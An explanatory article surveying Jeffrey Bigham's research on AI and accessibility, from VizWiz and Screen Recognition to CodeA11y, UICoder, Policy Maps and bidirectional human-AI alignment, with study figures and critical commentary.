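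Workers then flagged 4,626 questions whose pictures showed a face, a name, an address, a card number or anything else that might identify someone. Two of the researchers checked the rest and removed another 2,693, catching things the workers had missed, such as a face reflected in a window or a local restaurant's menu that could help to place a person in a small town. A further 7,477 questions were excluded because their recordings contained fewer than two words, and about 2,200 more dropped out before the final set of 31,173. The researchers collected ten new answers from workers for each question in the final set.

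The result differed from the data that programs had trained on before. Many pictures were blurred, dark or badly framed because the photographer could not check them. Some questions began with "Hi" or "Okay", or lost their first words because the recording had started late. The most common question was "What is this?" For 28.6% of the questions, at least half of the workers said that the picture did not allow an answer. Makers of other datasets had mostly assumed that every question had an answer.

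Gurari and colleagues tested three leading programs of the time on the blind users' questions. The programs had been trained on VQA 2.0, a standard dataset of typed questions about web pictures, and scored about 14%. People scored 75% on the same measure, which rewards agreement with the workers' answers. The programs scored poorly in large part because they could give only the 3,000 most frequent answers in VQA 2.0, and only 824 of those were among the 3,000 most frequent in VizWiz.

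Further training on the VizWiz questions raised the scores to about 47%. These are the accuracy figures for the program that did best after the extra training:

| Correct answer | Share of questions | Before training on VizWiz | After training on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4.8% | 58.2% | 66.9% |
| A number | 1.7% | 7.1% | 22.0% |
| "Unanswerable" | 34.6% | 6.0% | 77.6% |
| Anything else | 58.9% | 14.3% | 29.4% |
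| All questions | 100% | 13.4% | 47.5% |

The improvement is less impressive than the bottom row makes it look. Multiplying each group's score by its share of the questions shows that more than half of the final 47.5% came from recognizing questions that had no answer. This is useful, because a blind user can then take another picture. But on the largest group of questions, which included naming things and reading text aloud, the program was still wrong about 70% of the time.

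Those scores are now out of date. Blind people today can ask general AI models their questions through services such as Be My AI, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 visually impaired people for *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) who used Be My AI to picture their surroundings, choose clothes and follow social situations. It sometimes described objects that were not there, or got a person's age or gender wrong. Users checked its descriptions against their memory and hearing, or asked a sighted person.

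*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study in which twenty blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The app described each photograph and then answered questions about it. The descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 for an earlier kind of captioning program that the same group had tested. The answers were much less reliable. Of 626 questions, the model got 22.2% wrong and declined to answer 10.8%. Errors were most common with text and graphics, and a blind person would have little chance of noticing some of them, such as a dose given as 200 milligrams instead of 100.

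In the 2010 field test of VizWiz, by contrast, the workers' first answer was usually correct. This does not show that the workers were better, because GPT-4o had already described the picture, and participants mostly asked about small details it had left out or wanted text read word for word. The 2010 count of correct answers also included accurate complaints about bad photographs. The model also replied without the wait for a worker. But a VizWiz user who heard three different oven temperatures knew that something was wrong, while a single fluent answer gives no such warning, and participants in the 2026 study rated the app as trustworthy.

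### Tools for developers and authors

Bigham's dissertation had looked for ways to work around developers who did not make their pages accessible, and most still do not. *CodeA11y* (Mowar, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey that found detectable accessibility errors on 95.9% of the million most popular home pages, with about 57 errors per page. Tools for finding such errors have existed for years, but developers have to know about them and want to use them. Many developers already write code with an AI assistant, and Bigham and his co-authors wondered whether the assistant could handle accessibility without being asked.

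Peya Mowar led the work as a master's student in robotics. Bigham and Aaron Steinfeld of the Robotics Institute co-chaired the committee for Mowar's resulting thesis, *Towards Automating Accessibility in Digital Authoring Workflows* (2025).

The team began by watching 16 programmers, nearly all students, edit the websites of BBC News and the software project Kubernetes, with and without the assistant GitHub Copilot. The tasks looked routine. One was to add a sign-up form, and the instructions did not mention that screen reader users need a label on every field. No participant asked Copilot for accessible code, not even the two who knew the official guidelines. Having Copilot did not significantly change how accessible the results were.

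Image descriptions went especially badly. Copilot supplied code with a blank or placeholder description and advice to fill it in, but participants pasted the code without doing so. Automated checkers often miss this mistake because a blank description is also the correct way to mark an image as decorative.

CodeA11y is an extension to Copilot with three parts, all using GPT-4o. The first writes the code, with standing instructions to assume that the developer knows nothing about accessibility and to follow the accessibility guidelines. The second reads the error log of an automated checker and suggests repairs to whatever the developer is working on. The third looks for steps that only a person can finish, such as describing a picture, and displays a one-line reminder.

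Twenty new participants used Copilot on one website and CodeA11y on the other. The researchers called it "Codally" and presented it as a general assistant, so that nobody would guess the purpose. They graded the accessibility of each result from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (good):

| Task | Copilot | CodeA11y |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling form fields | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Giving buttons enough color contrast | 0.7 | 1.3 |
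| Describing images | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Labeling links | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Each average covers only ten people, but the gain on form fields is large enough to be convincing. The gains on contrast and image descriptions are less certain because they are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which does not check whether CodeA11y made things worse. The difference on links was not significant.

CodeA11y did best where the model could finish the job alone. Nobody who used it left an image description blank, but half of them wrote an uninformative one. The editing program at first closed the tool's reminders too quickly, so after eight participants the researchers switched to boxes that stayed open, but people soon learned to dismiss those too. When asked afterwards whether they had come across any new coding practices, only four of the 20 participants mentioned accessibility. Mowar and colleagues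 took this as a sign that CodeA11y could improve code "silently", which is a fair point, since blind visitors benefit whether or not the developer notices. But a developer who has learned nothing will still write useless descriptions, and the researchers conceded that the tool was no substitute for education.

Mowar stayed on as a doctoral student and began working on the accessibility of research papers, which usually circulate as PDF files. A screen reader needs accessibility metadata to interpret a PDF: tags for headings, tables and captions, a reading order, and figure descriptions. Most scientific authors add this metadata by hand or not at all. Many of them write in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which they mark every heading and caption, but the software discards most of this structure when it produces the PDF. In *iTagPDF*, Mowar, Steinfeld and Bigham (2026) set out to recover it.

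Their program outlines the blocks on each page, reads the words in them, and looks for the piece of LaTeX that produced each block. If *T* is the collection of words in the block and *S* the collection in a piece of LaTeX, it calculates two scores:

forward overlap = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|

reverse overlap = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S*|

The forward score is high when the LaTeX accounts for most of the words on the page, and the reverse score is high when most of the LaTeX appears in the block. Using both scores guards against matching a short caption to a long section that happens to contain the same words. GPT-4o then chooses among the best candidates. The chosen piece of LaTeX shows the block's type, and its place in the source file gives the reading order.

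On 25 papers from two computing conferences, iTagPDF put 96% of the blocks in the right order, compared with 89% in the versions the papers' authors had submitted and 86% with Adobe Acrobat's automatic tagging. The authors' versions did better on figures, with 82% tagged and described, compared with 75% for iTagPDF. The researchers did not judge how good iTagPDF's descriptions were. Lindahl reported that the iTagPDF paper won a Best Paper Award at CHI 2026, the leading HCI conference.

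Bigham has also supervised postdoctoral researchers at Carnegie Mellon. Amy Pavel, who also worked at Apple while a postdoc, joined the University of Texas at Austin in 2022, according to a speaker's biography from SIGGRAPH Asia (2023). Atieh Taheri came to the HCII in the fall of 2024 on a President's Postdoctoral Fellowship, according to UC Santa Barbara's announcement, *Taheri*. On the personal site *Atieh Taheri, PhD*, Taheri describes working with Bigham and Patrick Carrington and designing technology, including virtual reality, that gives people with disabilities more opportunities for physical action.

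## Research leadership at Apple and later work on AI

Bigham started at Apple in July 2018, alongside his Carnegie Mellon post, according to an unofficial profile that is the only source for the date. He was there by May 2019, when his biography for a talk at the University of Washington described him as "spending time at Apple". He stayed at Apple, and by December 2025 he was Director of Human-Centered Machine Learning, according to MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar* notice for a talk he gave at MIT.

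Sources differ on his exact title. AppleMagazine, a trade site, called him Director of Human-Centered Machine Intelligence and Responsibility in its account of a workshop he led in 2024, while The Org's unofficial profile ends the title with "Responsible AI" instead. Both titles probably refer to the same job at different times. It is unclear when he became a director.

Apple uses the name Human-Centered Machine Intelligence for a group in its AI and machine learning division. Apple said in an April job advertisement, *AIML* (2026), that the group designs, studies and builds interactive technologies, and that its research scientists work with other Apple teams to ship products and also publish their research. Apple described the work in much the same way in August, so the same people seem to do both, though the company gave no figures for how they divide their time.

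The group's interests include running AI on the device itself. At the 2024 workshop, Apple's Mary Beth Kery spoke about compressing models to fit on a device, according to the company. Screen Recognition, the best-known product of Bigham's time at Apple, uses a model small enough to run on a phone.

### Screen Recognition

Phone apps need accessibility metadata just as PDFs do, and the app's developer has to supply it. A blind user may find an unlabeled button without learning what it does, and may never know a button is there if the metadata omits it.

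*Screen Recognition* (Zhang, de Greef and colleagues, 2021) cited a study in which the 100 most downloaded Android apps all had basic accessibility faults. Some developers did not know about accessibility, and others lacked the skills or put it off. Some old apps no longer had a developer. Volunteers had tried labeling apps and web pages for one another, but could not keep up with the number of apps and updates.

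Bigham and his 11 co-authors, all at Apple, tried to create the metadata from the picture on the screen, the part of an app that developers usually take most care over. To collect examples, ten workers went through the most popular free iPhone apps in 23 categories, excluding games, and captured 80,945 screens. Forty others drew a box around every visible element and marked it as one of 12 types, such as text, icon or slider. After discarding unsuitable screens, the researchers had 77,637 from 4,068 apps.

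On 59% of the labeled screens, at least one visible element had no matching metadata for a screen reader to use, and 94% of the apps had at least one such screen. These figures are estimates, because some of the unmatched elements may have been decorative and the researchers' lenient matching rules probably hid other gaps.

The next step was to train a model to find the elements in a new screenshot. The first one the team tried took more than a second per screen and over 120 megabytes of memory. The final version took about a hundredth of a second on an iPhone 11 and used 20 megabytes. The researchers tested it on 5,002 screens from apps it had not seen in training. They counted a find as correct if the model named the right type and its box *A* overlapped the workers' box *B* by more than half on this measure:

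overlap = area(*A* ∩ *B*) / area(*A* ∪ *B*)

They also tried an easier test, in which only the center of the model's box had to fall inside the real element. This matters in practice because a double tap in VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, activates whatever lies at the center. The scores below are average precision, which combines how many of the model's finds are right with how many of the real elements it finds:

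| Element | Boxes overlap by more than half | Center is inside the element |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, turned on | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Text | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Icon | 79.7% | 88.0% |
| Picture | 72.0% | 76.9% |
| Slider | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| Checkbox, selected | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Mean of all 13 classes | 71.3% | 75.4% |

The model often misclassified selected checkboxes as icons, which look similar and are far more common. Its average rises to 82.7% when classes are weighted by frequency, because it did best on common elements.

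### From boxes to a usable screen

Over five months, three blind quality engineers and two accessibility engineers at Apple tried successive versions and suggested improvements. A list of boxes was a poor substitute for a well-made app, so the team added text recognition, automatic picture descriptions and a program that could identify 38 common icons. The software identified the selected tab by its different color and was right on 90.5% of the screens where it found tabs.

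A second small model predicted whether an icon was a button. The researchers set a high confidence threshold, so 90% of the icons it labeled as buttons were buttons, but it missed about a quarter of the real ones. Screen reader users preferred this balance because they could still try tapping an icon that VoiceOver had not called a button, but found it confusing when a "button" did nothing.

The software then grouped related elements, because a user who swipes through a screen hears one element at a time. For example, it joined two lines of text if one was below the other and the gap was smaller than the height of the shorter line. It also joined pictures to their captions and icons to the words beneath them. On 300 screens, grouping cut the average number of stops from about 22 to 12. Of the 1,568 groups it made, 5.6% combined things that did not belong together, and the researchers found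 99 places where it should have grouped elements but didn't.

Finally, the software put the groups in reading order. It cut the screen into horizontal strips wherever a line could cross without touching an element, cut each strip into columns in the same way, and repeated this until no more cuts were possible. Ten accessibility experts had ordered the elements of 380 screens by hand, and the software matched their order exactly on 73.7% of the screens. Grouping mistakes caused many of the worst errors.

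### The test with VoiceOver users

Nine experienced VoiceOver users, four of them quality engineers at Apple, each chose three apps, mostly ones they had found hard or impossible to use. They spent ten minutes on each app with VoiceOver alone and then used it with Screen Recognition. The average usability rating rose from 2.08 to 3.73 on a scale from 1 (not usable at all) to 5 (completely usable).

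The participants knew who had made the new feature and always tried it second, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. Their accounts are more persuasive. One had downloaded a game that was completely unusable with VoiceOver, switched on Screen Recognition and reported, "Guess who has a new high score?" But another could not turn the pages of a book, because the app relied on a swipe from the edge of the screen with no visible cue. Screen Recognition also labeled an icon that moved an item down a list only as "down arrow".

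Apple released Screen Recognition in iOS 14, the 2020 version of the iPhone's software. Aupperlee (2021) reported in *CMU, Apple Team Improves iOS App Accessibility* that the paper on Screen Recognition won a best paper award at CHI 2021. Jason Wu, Bigham's doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, was one of the paper's authors.

Automatic repair could give developers an excuse to neglect accessibility, since it would make their apps somewhat usable anyway. Zhang and colleagues did not answer this objection directly, but conceded that their approach could seem "reactive" to the habit of designing for sight first. They hoped to build the model into developers' tools to catch missing labels before an app's release.

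Their own test also gives developers a reason to keep making their apps accessible. One participant rated a social media app 5 with ordinary VoiceOver and 4 with Screen Recognition. The app's developers had set VoiceOver to read only the essential parts of each post, while Screen Recognition also read out the likes, reposts and hashtags. The objection matters least for abandoned apps, which their developers will not fix anyway.

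### UICoder

Screen Recognition works backwards from a finished screen, whereas the language model in *UICoder* (Wu, Schoop, et al., 2024) writes the code for a new one. Jason Wu, Bigham and four colleagues trained it to use SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building app screens. Their starting model, StarChat-Beta, was bad at this, partly because the people who assembled its main collection of code had accidentally left out Swift, the programming language SwiftUI uses.

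Paying programmers to write thousands of examples would have been expensive, and the makers of stronger commercial models did not allow others to train on their output. So the researchers had StarChat-Beta produce its own examples by writing programs from descriptions of app screens. A compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejected any with errors. The researchers ran the rest, took screenshots and scored them with CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text. They kept the highest-scoring programs, removed near-duplicates, trained StarChat-Beta on what was left and repeated the process.

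Only 0.4% of the programs passed in the first round, but each round of training produced a better model and more usable examples. After five rounds the researchers had generated nearly a million programs. CLIP sometimes gave a high score to a screen that merely displayed the words of the description, so the researchers added a comparison with a screenshot of the real app.

For the final test, each model wrote programs for 200 new descriptions. Six members of the research team then compared screenshots in pairs without knowing which model had made them, and a program that failed to compile lost automatically. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a higher number means more expected wins:

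| Model | Programs that compiled | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88% | 1224 |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 1189 |
| UICoder (highest-rated version) | 79% | 1099 |
| WizardCoder | 23% | 870 |
| StarChat-Beta | 3% | 773 |

If *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the ratings of two models, the chance that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

This gives UICoder a 37% chance of beating GPT-4. The comparison dates from August and September 2023, and those GPT models are now several generations old. The improvement over StarChat-Beta is the more lasting result because it required no human ratings or code from a stronger model. The researchers also trained another model, MPT-30B-Instruct, on UICoder's training examples, and the share of its programs that compiled rose from 14% to 78%.

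The automatic checks also limited what the model learned. A compiler rejects a program with one mistake just as it rejects one with 50, so training favored simple screens, which were less likely to contain any mistake. CLIP scores reflected whether a screen matched its description but missed finer faults. Wu and colleagues found text overflowing its box, poor contrast and inaccessible controls in UICoder's output, so the method could reproduce some of the problems that Screen Recognition was meant to repair.

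### Policy Maps

No automatic check can decide whether a language model should summarize a violent text message, so companies write policies for such decisions. The people who wrote them at Apple told Lam, Bigham and colleagues that they worked from shared documents, slides and individual bug reports, and found it hard to know whether they had covered everything (*Policy Maps*, 2024). Michelle Lam of Stanford University led the research while working at Apple, and the team presented it at UIST in 2025.

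The researchers compared the job to making a map, which is useful because it leaves most things out. Their tool, Policy Projector, starts with cases, each consisting of something a user gave the model and the model's response. It plots them as dots, with similar responses close together, so that a designer can spot a cluster that no rule covers. The designer then defines concepts in plain language, such as "medical advice", and a language model finds the cases that match. Rules connect concepts to actions. One example in the paper reads:

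IF Medical Advice AND Endorsement, THEN suppress Endorsement AND add Source Attribution

The tool can also block a response or put a warning in front of it. To suppress or add a concept, it uses a handful of examples to train a small adjustment to the model's internal workings. This training takes about 24 seconds.

Twelve Apple employees who worked on AI safety each tried the tool for an hour. Their task was to write policies for a feature that summarizes emails and texts, using 400 deliberately difficult messages. They had first looked for gaps in an existing list of harms, and four found none. All 12 found gaps with the tool, though some of this difference may be due to the extra time, since everyone used the tool second.

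The participants wrote 24 policies, some of which made the feature less strict. One participant realized that a summary should not hide a threat, because the recipient may be in danger, and wrote a rule to show it with a warning. At the time, the tool allowed only AND between conditions, so the rule applied only to messages that matched all four of its concepts, including graphic violence. The participant had wanted OR for most of them. Lam and colleagues later added OR and NOT.

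One of the researchers labeled 300 cases by hand to check how well the tool matched cases to concepts. The tool's results matched the labels in 85.8% of cases. It found 99.2% of the cases that belonged to a concept, but only 67.2% of the cases it flagged did belong. The researchers accepted these false alarms because a person would review the matches. A rule that blocked messages automatically would need to be more precise. The 99.2% may be too high, because the sample included nearly all of the flagged cases but only about 18 of the roughly 388 unflagged ones for each concept, so any misses among the rest weren't counted.

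Training on five examples only partly suppressed the unwanted concept, which appeared in 31% of summaries, down from 72% before training. Training on a single example could fail badly. In one case, the model wrote "You guys are losers" when asked to remove name-calling from the summary of an insulting message.

Participants found it easier to write policies with the tool than in their usual work, but the study did not measure whether their policies were better. Bigham has continued to work on related problems. ML Anthology lists him as a co-author of *GenAudit* (2024), on correcting factual errors in language models' output, and *VLSU* (2026), on the safety of models that interpret different kinds of input together.

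### Alignment in two directions

*Policy Maps* was about making a model behave as people want, which is what researchers usually mean by AI alignment. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was only half of alignment. Hua Shen of the University of Michigan led the review, which had 24 authors, and Bigham was one of eight advisers. Meredith Ringel Morris, who had worked with him on VizWiz and was by then at Google DeepMind, was one of three leading advisers.

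The group defined bidirectional human-AI alignment as two connected processes. The first, aligning AI to humans, uses what people specify to train, steer and customize AI. The second, aligning humans to AI, covers how people change their thinking and behavior in response to AI, and aims to help them understand, criticize, work with and adapt to it. The group also wanted people to be able to step in and stop an AI system, so the second process does not mean simply deferring to AI.

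The researchers searched 34,213 publications, nearly all from January 2019 to January 2024, and selected 411 from machine learning, natural language processing and human-computer interaction. Their main finding was that these papers largely treated alignment as a fixed, one-way task and paid too little attention to how people and AI affect each other over time. They cited one study in which explanations that AI developers thought effective did not help people find a system's errors, and another in which an AI assistant changed how people wrote.

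The review also identified narrower gaps. Most studies of how people convey their values to AI used direct feedback such as ratings, and few looked at what people reveal through their behavior. Many studies examined ways to explain a particular AI decision to users, but few examined how to teach people the general skills needed to use AI well. Most research on collaboration assumed that the AI was a less capable assistant. Shen and colleagues also found no work in their sample on several of the 69 human values they listed, including loyalty and protecting the environment.

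Some of these gaps may reflect where the group looked. Its members acknowledged that they came mainly from computing and searched mainly computing research, so they would have missed much of what psychologists and social scientists have written about AI's effects on society. Their search better supports the finding that computing fields neglected those effects than the claim that the effects remain largely unexplored. A revised version, *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and called on researchers to define alignment explicitly.

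### The grand challenges

In his May 2019 talk, Bigham set out what he called "grand but practical challenges" in accessibility for AI. He wrote in the abstract that machines that perceive and reason as people do were still many years off, but that AI could already help people who perceive or reason differently. His examples were visual assistance for blind people, detecting dyslexia and helping people who have it, adaptive sports, live captions, and aids for people who have difficulty communicating.

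He returned to the subject at MIT on December 9, 2025, according to MIT CSAIL's calendar, in a talk called "Revisiting 7 Grand Challenges in Accessibility". When he spoke at Virginia Tech on February 6, 2026, he had raised the number to eight and added "in the Age of AI" to the title. In the abstract, which was the same for both talks, he wrote that many of the challenges require a system to perceive the world and interpret it well enough to convey information in another form, such as speech instead of a picture. He planned to consider how far rapid advances in AI had brought the field, and what new challenges had appeared once some of the old ones were solved.

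According to MIT CSAIL's notice, Bigham concentrates on accessibility because he sees the field as "a window into the future". He says people with disabilities are often the earliest adopters of AI. He gave no figures for this, but VizWiz offers some support, since its blind users were asking questions about their photographs years before general AI models could answer them.
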